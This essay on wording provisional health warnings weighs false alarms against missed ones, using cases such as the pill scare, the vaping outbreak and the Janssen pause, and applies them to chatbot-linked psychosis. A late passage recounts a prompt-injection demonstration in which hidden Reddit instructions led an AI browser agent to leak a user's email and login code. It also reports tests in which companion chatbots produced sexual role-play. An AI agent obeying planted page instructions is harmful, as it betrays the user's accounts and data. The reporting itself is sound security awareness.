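If about 1.5 million women were taking the newer pills and all had switched to older ones, they would have avoided about 225 clots a year and perhaps two to five deaths. But newspapers reported a doubled risk, and many women stopped taking the pill, although officials had told them not to stop suddenly. After falling for five years, abortions in England and Wales rose by about 13,600, or 9%, in 1996. Women who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant also increased their risk of clots.

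Given the timing, the letter probably caused much of the rise in abortions. The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused all of it, and abortions stayed high in 1997, when one might have expected the panic to have passed. Even if the letter caused only a quarter of the increase, that would be 3,400 abortions, compared with 225 clots.

Hansen and Tickner classify cases by whether the hazard exists, so by their definition they are right to list the pill scare as a real risk. But this means a warning that does more harm than good can still count in favour of precaution.

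### Antidepressants for young people

In 2003 British regulators advised doctors against giving most of the newer antidepressants to people under 18. The FDA began issuing warnings the same year, and in October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning on the label, its most prominent kind. The agency had pooled 24 randomised trials with about 4,400 young patients. About 4% of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo, and nobody died by suicide.

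Prescribing then fell. Christine Lu and her colleagues studied records from 11 American health plans in a 2014 *BMJ* paper. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the earlier trend among adolescents, 24% below it among young adults, and 14.5% below it among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a measure of suicide attempts, were 22% above trend among adolescents and 34% above among young adults. Completed suicides did not change.

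Catherine Barber and two Harvard colleagues replied in the same journal that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many are accidental or recreational and most attempts involve other means. Other national data on self-harm showed no similar rise. A British study led by Benedict Wheeler found that prescribing to under-18s fell by about half, with no matching change in suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm.

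An earlier dispute was about deaths. In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues linked the warnings to a 14% rise in youth suicide in the United States between 2003 and 2004. Critics noticed that American prescribing had barely fallen by then. In a 2024 review, Soumerai, who had studied the aspirin warnings, and several colleagues agreed with Gibbons, concluding that the boxed warning had reduced treatment and increased suicides.

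The evidence that young people received less treatment is strong. Whether more of them harmed themselves as a result is much less clear, and the British data are strong evidence against it. But the warning was meant to reduce suicidal behaviour, and there is little sign in any of these studies that it did.

### Paracetamol in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol, because of a supposed risk of autism. The same day the government announced a change to the drug's label, according to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review that compares the episode with the MMR scare.

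The suspicion had some basis. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* cites a review of 46 studies, most of which found a positive association with developmental disorders. But women take paracetamol for fever, infection and pain, and those conditions, or the genes of people prone to them, might explain the association. Researchers can remove much of this problem by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not the other.

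The warning about taking paracetamol (acetaminophen) in pregnancy was very probably a false alarm. *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the sibling studies and found an odds ratio for autism of 0.98, where 1 means no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.03. About one American child in 31 has an autism diagnosis, so even the top of that interval would mean only about one extra case per 1,000 exposed pregnancies. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reports another sibling study with the same result, though such studies can miss a small effect if records of who took the drug are poor. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer review in which the associations shrank as the quality of the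 evidence rose, though small ones remained in some analyses.

Emergency departments ordered less paracetamol for pregnant patients within weeks of the White House announcement about the drug and autism. Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett examined 88,857 emergency visits by pregnant patients between the announcement and 7 December, according to HealthDay's *Reduction in acetaminophen orders in ED after White House briefing*. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that orders were about 10% below the expected level over the whole period and 20% below it in the third week. Orders did not change among comparable women who were not pregnant, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026). That comparison strongly suggests that the announcement caused the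 drop, although the researchers do not claim to have proved it.

They did not measure how patients fared or what women took at home. The likely harm is untreated pain and fever, because many other painkillers carry a risk of birth defects. The aspirin warning of the 1980s was easy to follow because paracetamol was a safe alternative, but pregnant women in 2025 had no comparable alternative to paracetamol.

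### Whether false alarms wear out trust

Officials often fear that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning. This "cry wolf" effect is easiest to study with tornadoes, because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon learns whether a tornado came. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where recent warnings had more often been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the local share of false alarms (roughly the typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. In a 2015 survey study, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter.

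JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, published in 2019. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not affect whether people protected themselves, and those who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. In both survey studies, people's beliefs about the number of false alarms had no relation to the true number, so it is puzzling how the true number could change behaviour at all. The surveys relied on what people said they had done or would do, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

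Laboratory work may reconcile these findings. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide repeatedly whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. Volunteers made worse decisions when the program's false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Volunteers who were given the probability of freezing made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice. If the same holds elsewhere, a few false alarms damage trust only a little, while a great many damage it more.

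Missed alarms also cost trust. In a survey by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, people who thought forecasters missed tornadoes trusted them less, as did people who thought they raised false alarms. The action threshold should therefore include both losses. If a false alarm costs *F* in trust and a missed alarm costs *M*, an agency should advise when

*p* > (*K* + *F*)/(*G* + *F* + *M*)

In the illustrative advice about long chatbot sessions, an *F* of 200 raised the threshold from 20% to about 27%. Adding an *M* of 200 lowers it to 25%, so fear of losing trust is a weaker reason to stay silent than it first appears.

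These numbers may not apply to health advice. A false tornado warning wastes an hour in the basement, but a false warning about a medicine or a chatbot can last for years, and the person who follows it may never learn that it was wrong.

### Why some errors cost so much more than others

The cases differ enormously in cost, and whether the hazard was real explains little of the difference:

| Advice | What many people did instead | Cost |
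|---|---|---|
| Saccharin label (false alarm) | Used other sweeteners, or ignored the label | Small |
| Lay babies on their fronts (false alarm about choking) | Adopted a more dangerous position | Tens of thousands of deaths |
| Pill letter (real hazard) | Stopped using reliable contraception | Probably thousands of abortions |
| Antidepressant warnings (real hazard in trials) | Often went without treatment | Less treatment; effect on self-harm disputed |
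| Paracetamol warning (very probably a false alarm) | Some went without pain relief | Unmeasured |

The harm a warning did depended mostly on what people did instead. The aspirin warning would have done little harm even if aspirin had turned out to be safe, because paracetamol worked. The pill letter is a harder case, because doctors could prescribe a good substitute the same day, but many women chose a worse one. An adviser therefore has to predict what people will do, which may not be what the advice recommends.

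Advice that reaches more people does more harm if what they do instead is harmful. Spock's advice reached nearly every parent, so a risk too small for any one family to notice killed thousands of babies. Warnings also affect people they aren't meant for, as the fall in older adults' use of antidepressants shows. An agency that advises only people with psychotic illness about chatbots should expect some healthy users to stop using them too, and some of those users will lose a source of support.

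Absolute risks help people see whether a danger justifies a drastic response. "Twice the risk" alarmed women who might have accepted 15 extra clots per 100,000. A headline that chatbots triple the risk of psychosis would also sound frightening, but at the pooled background rate, tripling would mean a rise from about 27 to 80 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Absolute figures don't fully solve the problem, though, since antidepressant prescribing fell even though the FDA published the 4% and 2% figures.

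For chatbots, what people would do instead is the least certain of these factors. Someone who no longer confides in one at two in the morning might go to sleep, ring a friend, search for suicide methods or lie awake alone. Before the advice went out, a psychiatrist could ask 50 patients which they would do.

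## How to word provisional advice

Careful wording can make people less likely to respond to a warning by doing something worse, as many women did after the 1995 pill letter. An agency that acts on a few reports should say openly that its advice is provisional and state the conditions under which it would change that advice.

### What the advice should contain

| Element | Reason for including it |
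|---|---|
| What doctors or others saw, and in how many people | Readers can judge the evidence, and can tell later whether it has grown |
| What nobody knows yet | A later correction looks less like incompetence or concealment |
| Whom the advice concerns, and whom it does not | People at risk recognise themselves, and others don't give something up for nothing |
| What to do, and what to do instead | People are less likely to choose a worse substitute |
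| The absolute risk, or a plain statement that nobody can give one | Readers don't have to guess the danger from the tone |
| When the agency will review the advice | The advice doesn't outlast its evidence |
| What would change it | Outsiders can check whether the agency keeps its word |

Official guidance supports most of this list. WHO's *Outbreak communication guidelines* recommend announcing an outbreak as early as possible, because the news will get out anyway and the first official message affects how much people trust later ones. The first two principles of the US equivalent, the CDC's *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) Manual*, are to be first and to be right, according to a summary in ASSET's *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)*. These conflict when an agency has only a few reports. The manual resolves the conflict by allowing an accurate message to include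 what officials don't know and what they are doing to find out.

CDC's checklist *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication* also tells officials not to over-reassure people and to give "anticipatory guidance" about what is coming. In 1976, US officials expected some people to die by coincidence after swine flu vaccination but failed to warn the public beforehand. An agency that issues advice about chatbots should say in advance that publicity will probably bring in more reports, even if the harm stays the same.

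The FDA has long published information about possible drug risks, often while it is still deciding whether to take regulatory action. In its early notices, the agency has usually stated that it has not concluded that the drug causes the harm. According to Drug Topics' *New guidance for FDA communication issued*, the aim is to let doctors and patients consider the information despite the uncertainty. FDA's *Drug Safety Information*, the 2007 guidance behind this practice, has a section on how the agency will update what it publishes.

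Agencies most easily omit the last element in the table. *From perception to action in public health emergencies*, a 2026 framework, recommends naming the evidence that would trigger a revision and telling people what they should do differently if that evidence appears. "This advice may change" is too vague to do either. According to *Post-COVID-19 WHO Reform*, officials who changed their advice on masks in 2020 often did not explain why, which made their decisions look arbitrary.

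The same framework recommends separating statements about evidence from recommendations, which is especially useful when the action threshold is low. An agency can write "we do not know whether chatbots make psychosis worse", followed by "if you have had psychosis, keep your sessions short". The advice can be firm even though the evidence is uncertain, because a 30% chance of harm can be enough to justify it. Writers who mix the two tend to produce sentences such as "people may wish to consider possibly limiting use", which leave readers unsure what to do.

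### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Much of the official guidance is based on expert opinion and lessons from past disasters, as WHO's *Emergencies* (2018) acknowledges. Experiments can partly check it. Researchers often report the results as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. They usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

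*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the figure (*d* = −0.15) and had no clear effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust more, both in the figure (−0.55) and in the source (−0.21). Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers did not notice that it signalled uncertainty. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range made no significant difference to trust.

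*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the covid pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague caveat reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

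These results are less encouraging for anyone advising on chatbots, because no one can give a credible range for the risk of psychosis. The main uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence, and admitting that seems to reduce trust more than giving a range does. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed Americans an infographic about eye protection against covid. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less (*d* = 0.25) and thought eye protection less effective (*d* = 0.19) than people told nothing about its quality. Some of that drop is appropriate, since weak evidence deserves less trust.

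Disagreement among experts is even harder to communicate. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found no studies in which reporting disagreement helped. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that reporting disagreement slightly lowered credibility (*d* = −0.12), whereas admitting a gap in knowledge slightly raised it (0.09). If psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots trigger psychosis but agree on what patients should do, the advice should make the agreement clear.

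Most of these experiments measure trust immediately, before anyone learns whether the message was right, so they don't show what happens to trust when provisional advice is corrected. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) told 328 British adults about a hypothetical vaccine. One group heard an official say that it was 60% effective, and the other heard that it was 50% to 70% effective and why the estimate was imprecise. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. After they learned that the true figure was nearer 40%, the group told 60% lost more trust (*d* = 0.34) and became less willing to have the vaccine.

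*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports an experiment that more closely parallels a missed alarm. Its 800 participants read that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and then that it had one. Trust held up better when the authority had admitted uncertainty at the start. The participants were mostly young and educated, and Dries calls the set-up "very artificial" in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

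The effect of a caveat also depends on what readers already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025), caveats lowered trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raised it among those who doubted it. If this holds for advice about chatbots, a caveat will lower trust among people who already fear AI but may help to persuade heavy users, whom the advice most needs to reach.

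Admitting uncertainty generally seems to do little harm. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. But most of those studies used invented messages from invented officials, so two real cases are worth examining.

### Vaping: advice about the wrong category

In summer 2019 American doctors began to see young people with severe lung injuries who had recently vaped. The patients had used various devices and liquids, including some containing nicotine and others containing THC, the main intoxicating ingredient in cannabis. The CDC changed its advice as the evidence came in:

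| Date | Evidence | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2019 | 215 possible cases, no common product | People worried about the risk should consider not using e-cigarettes |
| 6 September | More than 450 possible cases; in Illinois and Wisconsin, 84% of 53 patients had used THC | People should consider not using e-cigarettes |
| 27 September | Of 514 patients with information, 77% had used THC and 16% had used only nicotine | Consider not vaping, particularly THC |
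| 8 November | Vitamin E acetate, an oily additive, in lung fluid from all 29 patients tested | Do not vape THC; the broader caution remains |
| 17 January 2020 | Vitamin E acetate in 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people | Do not vape THC, particularly from informal sources; the CDC drops its advice against all vaping |

By February 2020 the CDC had counted 2,807 patients admitted to hospital or dead, including 68 deaths.

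*Lessons from the public health responses to the US outbreak of vaping-related lung injury* (Hall, Gartner and Bonevski, 2021) criticised the early advice. Millions of people had used nicotine e-cigarettes for years without such an outbreak, so a new contaminant was a more likely cause than vaping in general. But most Americans understood "e-cigarettes" to mean nicotine products such as Juul. A smoker who read the advice could reasonably have concluded that switching to e-cigarettes was more dangerous than continuing to smoke.

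Survey evidence suggests that many people did conclude this. Dhaval Dave and colleagues estimated in *News that takes your breath away* (2020) that the first news of the outbreak raised the share of Americans who thought e-cigarettes more harmful than cigarettes by about 16 percentage points. News linking the outbreak to THC reversed only about half of that rise.

The CDC could not tell whether patients who denied using THC were telling the truth, because many were teenagers or lived where cannabis was illegal. Broad advice was defensible in August, when nobody had found a common product, but much less so by 6 September. From the start, the CDC had warned people against buying THC products off the street, but as a secondary point. Given the 84% figure, it could have led with that warning and added that it could not yet rule out nicotine products. It did soon tell former smokers not to go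 back to cigarettes, which was the most important thing for them to know.

"AI" is an even broader category than "e-cigarettes". A warning about "AI" would cover spam filters and translation software, and people might apply it to whichever product they know best.

### The Janssen pause

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, and the agencies had six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, combined with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Coincidence was unlikely because the combination is extremely rare, and European regulators had just linked a similar syndrome to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used related technology.

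The joint statement had most elements of provisional advice. It gave the number of cases and doses, described the patients (all women aged 18 to 48) and called the events extremely rare. It listed symptoms that recently vaccinated people should report, such as severe headache, and warned doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous. It also said the CDC's vaccine advisers would meet the next day. People could have the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead, which already made up more than 95% of the doses given.

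The agencies did not say what evidence would end the pause. The FDA's acting head said she expected it to last "a matter of days". The advisers met the next day but postponed their decision until they had more data, and the pause lasted ten days. CDC's *Psychology of a Crisis*, a set of training slides, recommends that officials "under promise and over deliver". A fixed review date and a list of the missing data would have been safer than a forecast.

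By 23 April the agencies knew of 15 cases among about 8 million doses, and the advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination. The risk estimated from the first reports was about 0.9 per million doses. The new estimates were 7 per million for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million for older women. The first average had greatly understated the risk to the group most affected, partly because doctors had not yet recognised some cases. Some advisers who voted no wanted a clearer warning for younger women. An early rate from voluntary reports should therefore carry a note that it is probably too low, and a separate figure for the most affected group should be added as soon as one is available.

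Surveys produced conflicting evidence about how the pause affected confidence. YouGov found that the share of Americans who thought the Janssen vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%. In a survey by KFF, a health policy organisation, one in five unvaccinated adults said that news of the pause had changed their mind about covid vaccination in some way. But the share of adults who had been vaccinated, or wanted to be as soon as possible, rose from 61% in March to 64% in April. In an Axios/Ipsos poll, nearly nine in ten of those who had heard of the pause thought it was the responsible decision.

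Vaccinations peaked at about 3.4 million a day around the time of the pause and fell to about 2 million by mid-May. That fall doesn't settle the matter either, because by then most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose. The pause clearly damaged confidence in the Janssen vaccine, as an accurate warning should, but the evidence that it put many people off vaccination altogether is weak.

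The suspicion proved correct. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and in May it restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

### Whether to simplify so that people act

Some health officials would leave out most of the caveats. A person in the early stages of mania will not read seven elements, and a parent who sees the advice on a phone may read only one line. Caveats can also reduce compliance. In *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations* (Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan, 2022), 596 Americans read advice not to sanitise their phones every day. Half were also told that the study behind the advice had tested only landline phones. This caveat lowered the odds of accepting the advice (odds ratio 0.63). If 60% of people would accept the plain version, about 49%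 would accept the version with the caveat.

A simple message also spreads further. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) found that posts about science spread less when they expressed uncertainty (*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*). If a warning could prevent suicides, it seems irresponsible to word it in a way that fewer people will share.

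But in the second stage of the landline experiment, participants learned that new tests on mobile phones favoured daily sanitising and that officials now recommended it. About 71% of those who had read the caveat said they were likely to follow the new advice, compared with 65% of the others. The gain came from people who had not been inclined to clean their phones, while those who already were became, if anything, less likely to comply. The caveat was also unusually damaging, because a study of landlines is a poor reason to give any advice about mobiles, so readers had good reason to discount the first message.

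The experiment suggests that confident wording is better suited to advice that is unlikely to change, but advice based on a few case reports is quite likely to change. Even when confident wording persuades people, it may impair their judgment. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones. The persuasive message about nuclear power won more support even though readers found it less trustworthy. For vaccines, the two styles produced similar intentions to get vaccinated.

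Dries told Undark that the choice between informing people and getting them to act depends on values. For chatbots, the case for informing people is strong because an agency cannot know how much a lonely person gains from using one. Even when the evidence is complicated, an agency can give a one-line instruction that links to a page explaining the doubts, as long as the instruction itself is accurate. For example, it could say "Keep chatbot sessions short if you have had psychosis" but not "Chatbots cause psychosis," which goes beyond the evidence.

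### Whether to shade a message to prevent panic

Officials may also be tempted to understate a danger, or give a misleading reason for their advice, because they fear how people will react. This fear is sometimes justified, as when shoppers emptied shelves in 2020. A frightening announcement about chatbots might send thousands of healthy users to psychiatric clinics that already have waiting lists.

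Panic in the strict sense, where people flee or act without regard for others, is less common than officials expect. The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed the evidence in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and concluded that people in disasters usually stay fairly calm and help one another. WHO warns that people are more likely to overestimate a risk if officials withhold information. In its slides, the CDC tells communicators to let people feel fear and give them meaningful things to do.

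The risk of hoarding is a better argument for shading the truth, because someone who expects a shortage may have good reason to stock up. Even so, the agency can give its real reason, as officials could have done when surgical masks ran short in 2020. Some people would have bought masks anyway, so honesty might have made the shortage worse. But a misleading reason has to be retracted later, and the agency then needs the trust of people who know it misled them. When the warning is about chatbots, the agency can prevent much of the rush to clinics by telling people without symptoms that they don't need an appointment.

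An agency that warns about suicides linked to chatbots should leave out detailed accounts of the methods used. Such accounts can lead to imitation, so guidelines for journalists advise against publishing them. Leaving them out does not mislead readers about the size of the risk or the strength of the evidence.

### A worked rewrite

Consider the warning "AI causes psychosis, stop using it." "AI" is far too broad, "causes" states as fact something nobody has established, and "stop using it" applies to everyone and offers no alternative. An agency might replace it with this hypothetical notice:

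> **Chatbots and psychosis: interim advice, 5 December 2026.** This advice is for people who have ever had psychosis or mania, and those close to them. We are not advising anyone else to stop using chatbots. If you have no symptoms, you do not need an appointment. Medical records in Denmark and Tennessee describe 39 patients whose delusions or other psychotic symptoms seemed to get worse with chatbot use. We do not know whether chatbots were the cause, and some of these people might have become worse anyway. Nobody can yet say how great the risk is. This notice may prompt more reports, which would not in itself mean that the problem is growing. Keep each conversation under 30 minutes, and avoid chatbots at night when you are sleeping badly. We chose 30 minutes because it is easy to remember; no study has tested it. If a chatbot encourages a belief that worries people close to you, stop the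 conversation and talk to someone you trust or your care team. If a chatbot is your main company, plan with someone what you will do instead. Keep taking any prescribed medicine. If you might harm yourself or someone else, call emergency services or a crisis line now. We will review this advice by 5 March 2027, or sooner if a major chatbot changes substantially. We will extend it if a controlled study finds that chatbots bring on psychosis in people with no history of it, narrow it if only some products are responsible, and withdraw it if a study large enough to detect a meaningful rise in relapses finds none.

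The notice gives the 39 cases but not the number of records searched. The two searches covered about 270,000 patients. With both figures, a reader could easily calculate a risk of one in 7,000, but the records are too incomplete to support that estimate.

Many people will see only a headline or a screenshot, so the agency should write its own short version: "If you've had psychosis or mania, keep chatbot sessions under 30 minutes, and avoid them at night if you're sleeping badly. This is interim advice, due for review in March 2027." The short version should include the review date because a screenshot can circulate long after the agency has withdrawn the advice.

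## Advice already given about AI

The advice already given about AI ranges from one psychiatrist's social media post to official fraud warnings. The same questions apply to all of it: who gave it, to whom, on what evidence, what they recommended, how burdensome that is to follow, and when they will review it.

### What users have heard about mental health

On 11 August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at UCSF, wrote on X that he had seen 12 people hospitalised that year after losing touch with reality "because of AI". He did not say how many psychotic patients he had seen in the same months, or how many of them had used chatbots without trouble. So many young adults in San Francisco use chatbots that a psychiatrist there should expect some psychotic patients to be users by coincidence. A few days later, in a more careful account for Business Insider, he described other contributing factors,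 such as job loss, drug use and mood disorders. In the X post he mostly explained how a chatbot can mirror a delusion, which may have helped some families recognise one, but he did not advise them what to do.

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) followed in November, with input from a panel of 15 experts. The APA is the main professional body for American psychologists. It addressed the public, clinicians, developers, researchers and policymakers, and made eight recommendations:

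1. Do not rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment.
2. Prevent unhealthy relationships with chatbots and dependence on them.
3. Protect users' privacy and data.
4. Protect users from misrepresentation, misinformation, bias and tools that only seem to work.
5. Create safeguards for children, teenagers and vulnerable people.
6. Teach people how AI works and where it fails.
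7. Fund rigorous research and give researchers access to data.
8. Do not let AI distract from repairing the mental health system.

The first recommendation is the main one that users can follow themselves. In it, the APA accepts chatbots as a "supportive adjunct" to work with a therapist. Some of the best advice is in the details, and none of it is much of a burden. Users should tell their therapist which tools they use, avoid typing in information that identifies them, and watch for signs of over-reliance, such as hiding their use or preferring the chatbot to people.

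The APA acknowledged that research on general-purpose chatbots for mental health used methods that "do not allow for strong conclusions". But its first recommendation is justified even without proof of harm, because nobody has shown that chatbots work as a replacement for therapy.

The advisory is weaker on what people should do instead. The APA acknowledges that a chatbot may be some young people's only private or safe outlet, and that many Americans can't find or afford a therapist. Yet the main alternative it offers them is a qualified professional. It also asks researchers to study whether AI tools can safely support patients on long waiting lists, so it does not know whether its advice is right for them.

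In its recommendation about vulnerable people, the APA warns that chatbots can reinforce delusions in people "with or prone to disordered thinking". It tells clinicians, developers, policymakers and researchers what to do about this but, surprisingly, gives no advice to the people at risk.

In February 2026, Østergaard urged people with severe mental illness to be cautious about using chatbots, based on 38 patients' records. In Aarhus University's announcement, he did not specify whether this meant shorter sessions, no conversations about worrying beliefs, or no chatbot at all, so two patients trying to follow his advice might do very different things.

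Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents and campaigns on children's technology, has given the firmest advice. In April 2025 it published tests of three companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner: Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. Its testers, working with a Stanford psychiatry lab, got the chatbots to produce sexual role-play and dangerous suggestions, and the group concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. That November, in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), it rated the risk of using general-purpose chatbots for teenagers' mental health support as "Unacceptable", though it noted that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide. Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, reports that the testing took four months and included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

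Tests like these show that a product can behave badly, but not how often it harms teenagers or whether they would be better off without it. The advice on companions is still fairly easy to defend. Parents can recognise the products, the age limit is clear, and teenagers who give them up can still use other chatbots for homework. Following the advice on emotional support would require teenagers to give up much more. Common Sense Media estimates that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, which it defines to include emotional support, and some of them may have nobody else to talk to. Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether chatbots are safe to use for mental health help.

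### Alarms without instructions

Some of the most quotable statements ask nothing of users. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) describes an online workshop that more than 30 experts attended that January. They recommended that governments, health systems and industry:

- recognise generative AI use as a "public mental health concern", including the use of products that nobody designed for mental health;
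- include mental health when they assess and monitor AI;
- design mental health tools together with experts and people who have experienced mental illness.

An ethics centre at Delft University of Technology organised the workshop with WHO's support. The recommendations appear on WHO's website but come from the workshop's participants, so a headline saying "WHO warns" about chatbots would overstate their authority.

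The phrase "public health emergency" comes from a conference at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 19 and 20 October 2026. Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended (Chatterjee, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, 2026). *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) attributes the phrase to Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and one of the event's partners. The organisers' announcement, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026), has a much calmer headline. Participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, including mental illness, dependence and child development.

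In public health, an emergency usually means that harm is severe and growing too fast for ordinary procedures. Nobody has measured the rate of harm from chatbots or whether it is growing, so calling it an emergency goes beyond the evidence. Hashad might reply that officials also declare emergencies during outbreaks they don't yet understand, but in those cases they can at least count the infections.

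In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for the US Congress, published a short briefing, *Science & Tech Spotlight*, which reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That many young people would have to change their habits to follow Common Sense Media's advice. The Congressional Research Service (2026) had told Congress in August that the science on chatbots and mental health was "complex".

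These statements are not fully independent. Caroline Figueroa sat on the APA's expert panel and, according to TU Delft's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being*, helped organise the January workshop. Mitch Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology, was a staff consultant on its advisory and helped convene the Chapel Hill conference. The APA also refers parents to Common Sense Media for guidance. Such overlap is not improper in a small field, but when these bodies agree, it is partly because some of the same people have read the same evidence.

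### Medical answers, cloned voices and AI agents

Researchers have better evidence about medical answers than about psychosis, because they can run experiments. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults ten medical scenarios in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. Users often left out important details or misunderstood the replies. A high score on a medical exam does not guarantee good advice to a patient, though the models tested are now old and newer ones may ask better questions.

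ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It recommends checking chatbots' answers with a knowledgeable source. The burden depends on the question. Asking a pharmacist before changing a medicine takes a few minutes, but seeing a doctor about every answer would defeat the purpose of using a chatbot. Individual complaints add little to this evidence so far. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*, for example, describes an allegation, made in a lawsuit, that ChatGPT's treatment advice caused a man's mental health crisis.

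In voice-cloning fraud, a criminal uses software to imitate someone's voice, typically to phone a relative and beg for money. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano told a US Senate committee about a call in which she heard her daughter sobbing and a man demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe. As with most such calls, nobody could check afterwards whether software had produced the voice. But a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports* by Sarah Barrington and colleagues found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to check a caller's identity.

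AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel and are built into some browsers, create a different danger. A web page can contain hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, demonstrated it on Perplexity's Comet browser. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet found the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from their inbox and posted both on Reddit.

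That December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from other text. It advised developers to limit the damage a successful attack could do. The research firm Gartner went further and told companies to block AI browsers for now. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to run OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on computers that hold sensitive data.

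### Why a secret word needs so little evidence

| Adviser | Evidence at the time | Audience | What it asks | Burden on those who comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, December 2024 | Fraud reports and a method known to work | Everyone | Agree on a secret word | A few minutes |
| Common Sense Media, April and November 2025 | Tests of chatbots' replies | Under-18s and their parents | Avoid companion chatbots, and do not use any chatbot for emotional support | Small for some, large for teenagers with nobody else to talk to |
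| Sakata, August 2025 | 12 patients, no comparison group | Anyone on X | Nothing specific | Mostly worry |
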